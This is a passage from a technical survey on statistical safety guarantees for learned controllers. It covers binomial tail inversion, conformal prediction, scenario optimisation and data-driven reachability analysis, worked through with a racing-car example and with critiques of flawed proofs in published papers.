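for any choice of τ. Suppose the car has almost forgotten its state after two seconds, with β(200) = 0.001. A nominal 95 percent region from a one-minute run then has a true coverage of at least 91.5 percent. If forgetting takes 20 seconds, the guaranteed figure drops to about 61 percent. Barber and Pananjady also construct series that really do lose coverage on this scale, so a better proof couldn't improve the bound by much. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) reduces the loss by keeping only one in every K steps, with the best K depending on the mixing time.

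*Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) gives a useful rule of thumb that the effective sample size is roughly the number of nearly independent blocks. With blocks of 200 steps, one minute of driving gives about 30 effective samples. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Matni, 2024) derives a guarantee with a separate confidence level from a single run, provided that the system settles into a steady pattern and the influence of its past states fades. This guarantee includes an extra error term. At 95 percent confidence, with points 200 steps apart and negligible dependence between them, the term is about 53 percentage points for a one-minute run. Reducing it to 5 points takes nearly two hours of continuous driving.

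Slow mixing is the worst case. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) trained predictors on single simulated runs of 15,000 steps. With fast mixing, the results were nearly the same as with independent samples, but with slow mixing the predictor could stay biased towards the dominant mode for a long time. A car that takes the inside line for fifty laps before switching to the outside one would cause the same problem. *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes* (2026) establishes a mathematical limit by constructing two models that no method can reliably distinguish using a short run, because a slowly mixing system may never enter the region where they differ. This is the two-systems argument again, and here a longer run may not help unless it is very long.

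For the same amount of data, more runs are usually better than longer ones. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) compared ways of splitting 400 observations, from 400 runs of one observation to 25 runs of 16. For the midpoint scheme, the error rose steadily as the runs became fewer and longer. Longer runs can still help with estimating the dynamics, and *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) notes that in some regression problems every time step counts as a full data point. But a bound on the share of failed runs depends on the number of runs, which does not increase when each run is logged at a higher rate.

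Guarantees for single steps are also hard to combine into a guarantee for a whole run because, as Ma and colleagues point out, predictions can be arbitrarily correlated across time steps. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues handle this by adding up the miss rates, so a miss rate of α per step becomes at most kα over k steps. They calibrate on independent draws from the system's long-run distribution of states. At 100 steps per second, α = 0.001 guarantees 95 percent coverage over half a second and gives no guarantee over ten seconds. Keeping 95 percent coverage for a full minute would take about 120,000 independent calibration transitions.

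### Collecting the runs

The team should make its choices before seeing any results, because choices made afterwards can invalidate the probabilities. For the racing car, the procedure might be:

1. Fix the property and the horizon. The rule is 0.5 m from the boundary for 60 seconds. Overhead cameras locate the car to within 1 cm, and it can come up to 1 cm closer to the boundary between readings, so a run passes only if every reading is at least 0.52 m. A run that ends early in a crash counts as a failure, not as a short run.

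2. Declare the sampling distribution. The car starts from rest at a random point along the track, up to 0.3 m off the centre line and up to 10 degrees off its direction. A random number generator draws all the starts, and their number, in advance. The declaration also lists the fixed conditions, such as a freshly swept floor and a battery charged to at least 80 percent. The result won't cover rolling starts or dusty floors.

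3. Freeze the controller and set up the log. The team stores a checksum of the weights, resets any internal memory before each run, and records that memory and the current mode along with the physical state.

4. Test the assumptions in pilot runs. These include repeated starts and a few runs recorded at ten times the usual rate. They don't count towards the final result.

5. Split the runs at random into fitting, calibration and test sets. The fitting set is for building models and choosing settings, the calibration set is for computing thresholds, and the test set is for one final check. With 1,200 runs, the split might be 200, 300 and 700. Each run stays whole. If one run supplied both fitting and calibration data, the two would depend on each other near the cut, and Barber and Pananjady's analysis has to allow for a gap there. A team that fits nothing and only counts failures can put every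 run in the test set.

6. Keep a record of every run, including discarded ones. Suppose the 700 test runs show no failures, but the team threw out ten because the cameras lost the car. If that happens mostly near the walls, those ten may be the runs that matter most. Counting them as failures gives a failure rate of 1.4 percent, which no longer supports a claim of at most 1 percent. The team can safely exclude a run under a rule that it fixed beforehand and that uses only information from before the start, such as a low battery.

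7. Divide the confidence among the claims. Three bounds that each have a 0.001 chance of being wrong have up to a 0.003 chance that at least one is wrong. Wu and colleagues question an earlier method because it reuses the same allowance at several stages of the analysis. If the team wants an overall β of 0.001 for three bounds, it can give each of them a third of that.

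## Bounding the probability of failure from independent runs

Each test run of the racing car passes or fails. The number of runs, the number of failures and the chosen confidence level are enough to compute an upper limit on the violation probability.

### No failures

Let v be the unknown violation probability. One run passes with probability 1 − v, so N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − v)^N. If v is greater than some ε, a clean batch has a probability below (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to β and solving for ε gives

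ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

After N clean runs, the team can state with confidence 1 − β that v is at most ε.

Suppose the team drives 3,000 one-minute runs, or 50 hours in total, and none fails. At 95 percent confidence, the probability of failure per run is at most ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1 percent. At 99.9 percent confidence, the bound is 0.23 percent. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler and very slightly looser bound, ln(1/β)/N, which is about 3/N at 95 percent confidence. The number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with 1/β, but it doubles when ε is halved. Showing a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs, or 5.7 years of continuous driving, so rates that low need the methods of a later section.

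The 95 percent describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated tests, not the probability that this particular car has v below 0.1 percent. Calculating that probability would require a prior belief about v. Without a prior, the team can still say that a car with v = 0.2 percent would produce 3,000 clean runs only about once in 400 attempts.

The 0.1 percent is also an average over starting states. Wu and colleagues use Markov's inequality to limit how many of those states can be high-risk. If the average is at most 0.1 percent, at most 2 percent of starting states can have a failure probability above 5 percent, but the inequality doesn't identify which ones.

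### Some failures

If k of the N runs fail, the same reasoning uses the probability of seeing k or fewer failures when the violation probability is e:

Bin(k, N, e) = sum over j = 0, …, k of C(N, j) · e^j · (1 − e)^(N−j),

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs from N. The limit ε is the largest e for which this probability is still at least β. Statisticians call this calculation binomial tail inversion. The sum falls steadily as e rises, so a computer can find ε by repeatedly halving an interval. For the car's 3,000 runs, the results are:

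| Failures | Observed rate | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.23% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.31% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.43% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 0.80% |

With three failures, the team would need a batch of about 7,750 runs to support a limit of 0.1 percent.

Putting an upper limit on a small probability takes far fewer runs than accurately estimating an arbitrary probability. In *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, Blohm (2025) derives a standard sample size of (3/ε²) ln(2/β) for estimating any probability to within ±ε with confidence 1 − β. An accuracy of 0.1 percentage points at 95 percent confidence therefore requires about 11 million runs, whereas 3,000 runs without a failure are enough to establish an upper limit of 0.1 percent at the same confidence.

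### Split conformal prediction

The pass rate leaves out how close the car came to the edge. The team may prefer to know what clearance new runs will keep, and split conformal prediction answers that from the margins m of the calibration runs. (A margin of 0.04 m means that the car never came closer than 0.54 m.) The steps are:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a miss rate α and a score that is higher for worse runs, such as R = −m.
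2. Compute the scores of K calibration runs that played no part in training or fitting.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position p = (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Predict that the next run will have a score of at most q, which means a margin of at least −q.

The bound holds because the K calibration runs and the new run are interchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds q only if it takes one of the top K + 1 − p positions, which has probability (K + 1 − p)/(K + 1) ≤ α. Ties between scores can only lower the probability of exceeding q.

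With 300 calibration runs and α = 5 percent, p is 286. The rule ignores the 14 worst runs and sets the threshold at the fifteenth-smallest margin. If that margin is 0.04 m, the team predicts that a new run will stay at least 0.54 m from the edge. With fewer than 19 runs, p would be greater than K, and the rule could not give a lower bound on the margin.

### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

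The 95 percent in this example is an average over the new run and the random choice of calibration runs. If a thousand teams each collected 300 runs, set a threshold and drove one more run, about 950 of those extra runs would meet their team's threshold. But the true miss rate of any one team's threshold may be above or below 5 percent.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that if the analyst ignores the r worst of K runs, the threshold's true miss rate across calibration sets follows exactly a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and K − r. Its mean is (r + 1)/(K + 1). For the car, with r = 14 and K = 300, the mean is 4.98 percent, but the true rate is above 5 percent for about 46 percent of calibration sets and above 7.2 percent for one set in twenty.

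A guarantee for the set in hand needs a stricter threshold. The team fixes ε and β, then ignores only as many runs r as satisfy

Bin(r, K, ε) ≤ β.

For 300 runs, a 5 percent miss rate and 95 percent confidence, r is 8. The threshold moves from the fifteenth-smallest margin to the ninth-smallest. The team can then say with 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of new runs will fall below it. A reviewer who reads "95 percent coverage by conformal prediction" should ask which of these two rules the analyst used, because the difference matters with a few hundred runs.

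### Scenario optimisation with discarded runs

Scenario optimisation handles cases where the analyst wants to fit several numbers at once. Suppose the team wants the narrowest corridor that contains the car's runs, with one limit for how far it strays to the left of the centre line and another for the right. The procedure is:

1. Draw N independent runs. Each one imposes a constraint, in this case that the corridor contains the run.
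2. Fix the number k of runs that the solution may ignore.
3. Minimise the cost, here the total width, subject to all the constraints.
4. Remove a run that is holding the solution back, solve again, and repeat until k runs are gone.
5. Find the smallest ε that satisfies

C(k + d − 1, k) · Bin(k + d − 1, N, ε) ≤ β,

where d is the number of fitted values. With confidence 1 − β, a new run violates the solution with probability at most ε. This version of the theorem requires the constraints to be convex in the fitted values, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable.

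Each extra fitted value raises ε by at least as much as one more failure would in the binomial formula. With 3,000 runs, no discards and 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.10 percent for one value, 0.16 percent for the two-sided corridor and 0.52 percent for ten values. The factor in front raises ε further when both k and d − 1 are positive. O'Sullivan and colleagues explain that this factor disappears if exactly d runs always determine the solution and the analyst discards those d runs together at each round.

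With a single fitted value, the formula reduces to Bin(k, N, ε) ≤ β, the same condition as for the stricter conformal threshold. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that the conditions match because finding the conformal threshold is a scenario problem with one variable: minimise q subject to R ≤ q for every run except the r worst.

A variant called wait-and-judge solves the problem first and then bases ε on how many runs determined the solution. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues compared it with the holdout method, which fits a shape to one set of runs and counts violations in another. Both methods used 3,000 simulated runs and a β of one in a billion to fit a shape around the states the system reaches (see the next section). On the Duffing oscillator, a driven spring-like system with two state variables that can behave chaotically, wait-and-judge gave a limit of 3.5 percent after about 22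 minutes. The holdout method, with half the runs for fitting and half for testing, gave 1.8 percent in under 15 seconds. On a quadrotor with six state variables, wait-and-judge gave 5.1 percent after five and a half hours, and the holdout method gave 2.6 percent in under a minute. Wait-and-judge is slow because it solves the problem again for each run, with that run left out.

The limit on the probability of failure also depends on how the runs are split between fitting and testing. On the oscillator, Dietrich and colleagues got a limit of 87 percent when they kept only ten runs for testing. The zero-failure formula gives the same limit, so none of the ten can have failed. When they used only ten runs for fitting, the fitted shape was so poor that the limit was 78 percent.

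### Comparing the three methods

In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) worked out how the guarantees of the holdout method, conformal prediction and scenario optimisation relate to each other, and tested all three methods on the Duffing oscillator.

The link between the holdout method and conformal prediction starts from a known identity. The binomial limit for k failures in N runs is the 1 − β quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. Conformal prediction leads to the same distribution, but only if the analyst fixes k in advance. To use the observed number of failures instead, the analyst needs limits that hold simultaneously for all N + 1 possible values of k, so the allowed error probability β must be divided among them. The conformal limit is therefore the 1 − β/(N + 1) quantile,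 which is always higher than the binomial limit.

For the test, they fitted an ellipse to 1,500 simulated end states, set β to one in a billion and averaged the results of 50 trials:

| Test or calibration runs | Holdout limit | Conformal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The gap looks modest because β was so small that dividing it by 1,501 changed its logarithm by only about a third. The gap is much larger at common confidence levels. For the car with three failures in 3,000 runs, the 95 percent limit would rise from 0.26 to 0.60 percent.

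Conformal prediction and scenario optimisation both sort the scores and remove the worst ones, so they produce the same set whenever they remove the same number. Dietrich and colleagues also derive a sample size S and an ε that are supposed to make the two methods agree exactly, with the same parameters in both guarantees, but they report that solving for the two together was numerically unstable. Their formula for ε suggests a deeper problem, because for 1,500 runs it gives about 0.000016, which is too small for conformal prediction to set a finite threshold. The version by O'Sullivan and colleagues avoids this problem by fixing the number of discarded runs first.

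Instead of using the exact match, Dietrich and colleagues compared the two methods at a miss rate of 5 percent. With β again set to one in a billion, ordinary conformal prediction needed 72,347 calibration runs to bring the true coverage within half a percentage point of 95 percent. With that many runs, the scenario method discarded 3,231, and the two methods produced nearly identical sets. With 1,047 runs, enough to bring coverage within five points, the scenario method discarded only six and shrank the ellipse by 0.2 from a size of about 19.5, while conformal prediction shrank it by 3.2.

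The two sets in that last comparison come with different guarantees. By the formula in step 3, conformal prediction ignored 51 of the 1,047 runs, which is right for a 5 percent miss rate on average, but the true rate for this particular calibration set could be close to 10 percent. The scenario set, at nearly its original size, has a miss rate of at most 5 percent with near certainty.

Their advice is to use the holdout method for a tight limit with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation to fit a set and obtain its guarantee from the same data. They recommend conformal prediction mainly for correcting a poor set when average coverage is enough. If the correction must hold with stated confidence, they prefer the one-variable scenario problem, which is just as fast and needs fewer runs. For the racing car, this leads to the following choices:

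| What the team wants to know | Method | What it must fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| How often the car breaks the 0.5 m rule | Binomial tail inversion | The rule, N and β |
| What clearance most new runs will keep | One-variable scenario problem | N, ε and β, which determine k |
| The same, with an average guarantee | Split conformal prediction | K and α |
| Several limits fitted together | Scenario optimisation with d variables | N, k, β and convex constraints |

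### An error rate chosen after seeing the data

Some published safety guarantees are flawed because they rely on a value that was chosen from the data when it should have been fixed beforehand. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, checked sets of states that a neural network had marked as safe. In one example, with three vehicles avoiding one another, they simulated N = 3,684,118 starts from such a set and found k = 731 that were unsafe. They derived a guarantee from conformal prediction by setting its "user-chosen error rate" to (k + 1)/(N + 1), but the theorem holds only if the user chooses that rate without knowing k.

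Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, say that this paper and two others use conformal prediction invalidly. They explain the problem with two calibration runs, each scored as a pass or a failure. At one setting, conformal prediction outputs "pass" for the next run unless both calibration runs failed, in which case it outputs "pass or fail". The theorem then guarantees, for example, with at least 64 percent confidence, that the prediction has an error rate of at most 80 percent.

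Suppose the controller fails 90 percent of the time. Both runs fail in 81 percent of cases, and the prediction is then "pass or fail", which is always correct. In the other 19 percent of cases the prediction is "pass", which is wrong nine times out of ten. The theorem holds only because the "pass or fail" predictions cover 81 percent of cases, more than the 64 percent it requires. It therefore does not bound the controller's failure rate.

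Coppola and Mazo recommend a standard confidence interval for a proportion, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose one-sided upper limit is the binomial tail inversion. For two runs at 64 percent confidence, the upper limit on the failure probability is 40 percent after no failures, 80 percent after one and 100 percent after two. The analyst fixes all three limits before seeing the data, so the confidence applies to whichever one results. An analyst who instead picks a conformal setting to match the observed number of failures, k, uses a different theorem for each outcome and still has to prove that the combined procedure is reliable.

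The correction doesn't change the numbers in this case. The final formula in Lin and Bansal is the binomial one, and applying it directly to 731 failures gives the figure they report, at least 99.979 percent safe with 90 percent confidence. The mistake was in the proof, and it would have affected the result if they had used a conformal formula that doesn't coincide with the binomial one.

### One confidence budget spent several times

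As mentioned in the previous section, Wu and colleagues object to reusing the same β at every stage. Dividing β by the number of stages corrects this problem. With 50 stages and a β of 0.001, the division raises the number of clean runs needed for each bound by only 57 percent.

The same problem arises when a team keeps checking its results and stops as soon as the limit looks good enough. To avoid this, the team can fix the number of checks in advance and divide β among them. Alternatively, it can use a confidence sequence, which Wu and colleagues suggest for repeated inference. This is a series of limits that hold simultaneously at every sample size, so the team can stop at any time.

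Using the same data twice can also invalidate a guarantee. Wu and colleagues describe a 2020 method that sampled both starting states and moments in time, then applied the scenario theorem once to the states and once to the times. Both applications used the same sampled times, but by the second, the solution already depended on those times, so they were no longer a fresh sample. Drawing new samples for the inner guarantee corrects this.

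Wu and colleagues question several papers on barrier certificates that applied Chebyshev's inequality to a function an optimiser had selected using the data. The inequality holds for a function chosen in advance. An optimiser picks the function that looks best on the sample, which is more likely than others to look better than it is. A valid bound therefore has to cover every function the optimiser could have picked, as the scenario theorem does for convex problems. Wu and colleagues needed 15,053 sampled transitions to apply that theorem to their smallest example, which has four adjustable coefficients. The more general formula in their paper, which also allows non-convex families, would require about 127,000.

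### Many controllers or properties, one data set

Training usually produces many saved versions of a network. Suppose the team has 20 versions, each with a true violation probability of 0.1 percent, and tests each in 3,000 runs. Each version has a 5 percent chance of showing no violations. If the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one version shows none, and the team will naturally pick that one.

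Dividing β by 20 corrects for this, whether or not the results are independent. It raises the limit for a version with no failures from 0.10 to 0.20 percent. The team can instead use the existing runs to select a version and test only that one in 3,000 new runs, which brings the limit back to 0.10 percent. The same division works when 20 safety properties are checked on one set of runs, as Blohm notes for two properties.

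Searching for the largest set of states that passes a test is also a form of multiple testing. Lin and Bansal propose such a search, but they set β to 10^−16 in their case studies, so even a billion candidate sets would give a total error probability of at most one in ten million.

### Rules learned from the runs

Sometimes the team wants to learn the safety rule itself from data. The rule might be a signal temporal logic formula such as "whenever the speed exceeds a, it falls below b within c seconds", where the team chooses a, b and c so that every recorded run obeys the rule. The team cannot divide β among the candidate rules because there are infinitely many of them.

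Learning theory replaces the number of candidates with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. This dimension is the largest number of runs that the family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. The family "stay at least t from the edge" has dimension 1 because, for example, no value of t accepts a run with 0.6 m of clearance and rejects one with 0.7 m. Blohm shows that k thresholds on k separate quantities have dimension k.

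For a family of dimension d, Blohm derives a sample size s that is large enough if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · [ln(1/β) + d · ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))].

With confidence 1 − β, every rule in the family that has no violations among the s runs then has a violation probability below ε. The team can choose any of these rules, even after seeing the data. For rules with three thresholds, s is about 9,400 when ε is 1 percent and the confidence is 95 percent. A single rule fixed in advance would need only 299 runs without a violation.

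Rules about timing require more runs. Blohm uses a general theorem that limits the dimension to 2k · log₂(8e·l·n) for k parameters, where e is Euler's number and n is the number of distinct polynomial inequalities, of degree at most l, needed to check the rule. For a log of 6,000 readings, the speed rule involves about 18,000 linear inequalities, which gives a dimension of at most 111 and a worst-case sample of roughly 440,000 runs. Blohm also derives bounds specific to temporal-logic formulas, assuming the system's signals have limited variability, and reports manageable sample sizes in experiments.

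The racing team has two options that need fewer runs. It can restrict a, b and c to 100 preset values each, which gives a million candidate rules, and divide β among them. This requires about 1,700 runs. Or it can learn the rule from its fitting runs and then test that one rule on 299 new ones. The 1 percent claim then fails if there is a single violation, and the team can't adjust the rule and test it again on the same runs.

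## Estimating the set of states the system can reach

A bound on the failure rate applies to one safety rule. If the team later puts a camera mast beside the track, it has to check its runs against a new rule, and each extra check lowers its confidence that all the bounds hold. An estimate of the reachable set is easier to reuse. Suppose the team is 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of new runs stay inside a set S. Then, with the same confidence, at most 1 percent of runs enter any region outside S, no matter how many regions the team checks.

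Analysts can estimate the set of reachable states directly by fitting a shape to recorded states, or indirectly by fitting a model of the system, computing which states the model can reach, and enlarging that set to allow for the model's errors.

### Fitting a shape to the end states

Dietrich and colleagues run the system N times from random initial states and record the state y at time T in each run. They then choose a family of shapes defined by g(y, θ) ≤ 0, where θ lists the adjustable parameters, and look for the θ that gives the smallest-volume shape containing every sample.

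For an ellipsoid, the inequality can take the form |Ay − b| ≤ 1, where A is a symmetric matrix and b is a vector. With the car's five state variables, A has 15 adjustable numbers and b has 5, so d = 20 in the scenario formula. By that formula, an ellipsoid enclosing 3,000 end states misses at most 0.93 percent of new ones, with 95 percent confidence.

An ellipsoid can't represent holes or separate clusters. Suppose the toy car has to pass a cone on the centre line of a wide floor, and it ends up 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 m to either side of the line, with all six positions equally likely. In one dimension an ellipsoid is an interval, and the smallest one that contains the samples runs from −1.2 to 1.2 m, which includes the cone's position.

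A Christoffel function can separate the two clusters. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, use a polynomial version. It collects all products of the state variables up to a chosen degree in a vector z(y), averages over the samples to get a matrix M, and gives each state a score C:

M = (1/N) · sum of z(yᵢ) z(yᵢ)ᵀ, C(y) = z(y)ᵀ M⁻¹ z(y).

They also add a small multiple of the identity matrix so that M has an inverse. States that resemble the samples score low, and the estimated set contains every state that scores below a threshold.

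With degree 1 and a single variable, C(y) is 1 + (y − mean)²/variance. The cone's position then scores 1.0, lower than any of the samples, so the estimate still includes it. With degree 2, the samples score at most 4.0 and the cone's position scores 10.8, so a threshold of 4.0 leaves it out. Higher-degree estimates can follow more complicated shapes, but the vector z grows quickly: at degree 4 it has 126 entries for five state variables and 1,820 for twelve.

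The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the samples, has no settings, but it fills every hole. On an oval track, the car's possible positions form a ring, and their hull includes the whole infield. A union of small balls around the samples keeps the holes but extends beyond the reachable set by the radius of the balls. When Liu and colleagues used a radius of 0.05, the error levelled off near 0.05 however many samples they added.

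These shapes describe a single moment. For a rule that must hold for a full minute, the team can fit the shape to all the states the car visits during that minute and count a new run as inside only if it never leaves the shape. Each run then either passes or fails, so the holdout bound from the previous section applies.

### Propagating sets through a surrogate model

The indirect route takes more work. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, describe a version with four steps:

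1. Train a neural network on recorded runs to predict the trajectory from the starting state. This network is the surrogate model.
2. Use a network verifier to compute a set that contains every trajectory the surrogate can produce from the allowed starts.
3. On fresh runs, measure the surrogate's prediction errors, and use conformal prediction to find limits that a new run's errors will respect with the chosen probability.
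4. Enlarge the set from step 2 by those limits in every direction.

If a new run's errors stay within the limits, its true states lie in the enlarged set. Suppose the surrogate of the toy car is F(e) = 0.9e and the car starts within 0.6 m of the centre line. After ten steps, the surrogate is within 0.21 m of the line. If the error limit at that step is 5 cm, the real car is within 0.26 m of the line, with the probability guaranteed for that limit. A poor surrogate widens the limits but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

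A surrogate that predicts one step ahead is small, but its errors compound when it is applied repeatedly to reach later steps. An earlier method avoided this by using one network to map the starting state directly to the whole trajectory. For a one-minute run of the car, that network would need 30,000 outputs, and the verifier has to use looser approximations for large networks. Hashemi and colleagues divide the trajectory into segments and train a small network to predict each one directly from the starting state. They also use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which errors vary most, to get a tighter error box.

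### Adding up errors over time

When each step has its own error limit, the miss rates add up over the run, as they did for the single-step guarantees discussed earlier. At 1 percent per step, this sum, called the union bound, reaches 100 percent after 100 steps, so the guarantee is vacuous.

To guarantee 95 percent coverage over 100 steps, the team must keep the miss rate at each step to 0.05 percent. That requires at least 1,999 calibration runs, because the conformal rule gives no finite bound with fewer.

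A single score for the whole run avoids this:

R = max over t of w(t) · |prediction error at step t|.

The team computes one R per run and a single threshold q. If a new run has R ≤ q, its error is at most q/w(t) at every step t. Nineteen calibration runs are enough for 95 percent coverage on average, whatever the horizon. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 59 runs are enough for 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence.

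The weights w(t) affect how large the sets are. If typical errors are 1 cm at the first step and 20 cm at the last, equal weights give the first step an unnecessarily large limit of 20 cm or more. The team should therefore scale each error by its typical size, which it can estimate from runs it doesn't use for calibration. It should also scale the errors in each state variable this way. In a test with five variables, one of them 20 times as noisy as the others, Huang and colleagues found that leaving out the scaling made the volume of the final set 554 times as large.

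Using a single score doesn't stop the errors from growing. If the surrogate is 2 m off after ten seconds, the sets at that point will be at least 2 m wide.

### ReCORS

ReCORS, the method of Ma and colleagues, trains a controller and a surrogate together to make the result easier to verify. It first fits the surrogate to runs with random actions. In each training round, it collects new runs with the current controller, updates the surrogate on them, and then adjusts the controller to increase reward and keep the predicted states, including a margin for error, out of the unsafe set. The prediction horizon starts short and grows by one step whenever the predictions from the initial states used in training meet this safety condition, or after a fixed number of rounds.

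The surrogate's training gives extra weight to the state variables that matter most for the safety rule. In the two settings where Ma and colleagues removed the extra weight, verified safety fell.

Once the controller is fixed, they verify it as follows:

1. They drive 1,000 calibration runs and compute an error limit for each step, with a total miss rate α of 10 percent over the run.
2. For a new starting state, they apply the surrogate and the controller repeatedly and draw a ball around each predicted state, with the error limit as its radius. Together, the balls form a tube.
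3. The starting state passes if the tube doesn't touch the unsafe set.
4. They repeat this for N = 2,000 new random starts and count the number V that pass.

With δ = 0.05, they then state that the probability of a safe run is at least

(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

The square root, about 0.03, accounts for the random choice of the 2,000 starts. Even if every start passes, the formula gives only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83 percent.

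Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five reinforcement-learning methods that train controllers under safety constraints, including three called RESPO, CRPO and PPOLag. All seven settings are simulations:

| Setting | Controller inputs | Safety rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | Pole within 0.2 radians of vertical, cart within 2.4 m of centre | Useful guarantees for at least 50 steps; none beyond 20 for the rivals |
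| Lane following | 3 | Within 0.7 m of the lane centre and 45 degrees of its direction | Stronger guarantee than the rivals |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 12 | Limits on position and tilt, no collisions | Higher reward than the rivals; RESPO and CRPO also verified over long horizons, but their drones barely move |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 20 | As above | RESPO and CRPO again verified with nearly stationary drones |
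| Quadrotor with moving obstacles | State, goal and nearest obstacle | At least 0.5 m from the nearest obstacle | Stronger guarantee than all but RESPO, whose drone stays in place |
| Car driving to a goal | 72 | Avoid hazards and fragile objects | Stronger guarantee than the rivals |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 17 | Speed limit | Stronger guarantee; CRPO and PPOLag earn more reward |

Fifty steps of the pole-balancing task last 2.5 seconds, but Ma and colleagues also measured how often each controller broke the rules over much longer runs. ReCORS had very few violations, and did either far better than the other controllers or about as well as the best of them. Where it did about as well, its stronger guarantee may mainly reflect more predictable behaviour, since the other controllers were not trained to keep their tubes narrow.

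They computed the error limits both with a union bound and with a single weighted score, using 100 of the calibration runs to choose the weights. The two methods gave nearly the same guarantees in most settings because the errors varied little over time. In the two-dimensional quadrotor task, the union bound did better. But with 1,000 calibration runs and an allowed failure probability of 10 percent divided equally among the steps, the union bound can't give finite limits for runs of more than 100 steps.

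### Coverage for every fixed starting state

As printed, the theorem behind the ReCORS formula assumes that, for every fixed starting state, the tube avoids the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − α, which is what the verification is supposed to find out. The argument makes more sense if the theorem instead assumes that the real run from each starting state stays in its tube with at least that probability.

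Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't establish that either. Its 90 percent coverage is an average over random starts. If the surrogate is accurate in 90 percent of the starting box and always wrong in the remaining 10 percent, average coverage is 90 percent, but coverage is zero for starts in that 10 percent. More runs don't solve the problem unless the team adds an assumption such as smoothness, as the two-systems argument in the section on assumptions shows.

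This affects the formula. Let x be the probability that a random start passes the tube check. Multiplying x by 1 − α is only justified if tubes fail no more often among the starts that pass than among the others. In the worst case, all the failures are among the starts that pass, and average coverage supports only

P(safe run) ≥ x − α.

If x is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the product is 0.45 but the supported bound is 0.40. If x is 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the supported bound is zero.

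The published curves are probably close to correct where most starts pass. The formula also multiplies by 1 − δ, which is unnecessary if the team reports the confidence separately. If it does, and also chooses error limits whose 10 percent miss rate holds with stated confidence for the calibration set used, the corrected bound is V/N − 0.03 − 0.10. When all the starts pass, this bound is 87 percent, compared with 83 percent from the original formula. It is lower than the original only if fewer than about 72 percent pass.

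If the team only needs a failure rate, driving the 2,000 runs is far better. If none failed, the team could conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 99.85 percent of runs are safe. Tubes are useful for checking a new start without driving from it, and for giving the training program a measure of safety that it can improve step by step.

### Zonotopes and Koopman models

ReCORS builds a separate tube for each starting state, whereas Huang and colleagues use zonotopes to propagate the whole set of starting states at once. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of line segments that can be combined freely, like the two sides of a parallelogram. Applying a linear map to a zonotope or adding two zonotopes together gives another zonotope, so both operations are fast and exact.

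Their surrogate is a linear model with matrices A and B, fitted by least squares. If the set at step k is N(k) and the permitted inputs form the set U(k), the next set is A·N(k) + B·U(k). Finally, they add an error box at each step, calibrated with one score per run. On a linear system with five state variables and a horizon of five steps, the sets contained nearly every test run. They had less than half the volume of the sets from an established zonotope method, even though that method had the true noise bound and theirs had no bound. However, the established method covers every possible noise sequence, while theirs only has to cover 95 percent of runs.

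For nonlinear systems, the method fits a separate linear model with an offset at each time step. This gave 99.96 percent coverage on a two-variable system with a square-root term, whose slope is infinite at zero. Using a single linear model for all steps made the final set 2.8 times as large, and 67 times as large with a stronger nonlinear term.

They also tested a version of the direct route by calibrating a box on the recorded states themselves. The calibrated box had about a sixth of the volume of the zonotope set. It contained 97.7 percent of test runs that resembled the calibration runs, but only 11.3 percent of runs that began at a corner of the starting box and used an extreme constant input. The zonotope sets still contained all of those runs, because they cover every permitted start and input by construction and depend on calibration only for the noise and the model's error. That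 advantage depends on a good model, which is much easier to get for a linear system than for a car with slipping tyres.

In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) look for a representation in which a nonlinear system is nearly linear. One neural network converts the state into a longer vector whose next value is approximately a linear function of the current one, and a second network converts it back. The verifier has to bound only these two nonlinear maps, however long the time horizon. An error box computed with conformal prediction then covers the difference between the learned model and the real system.

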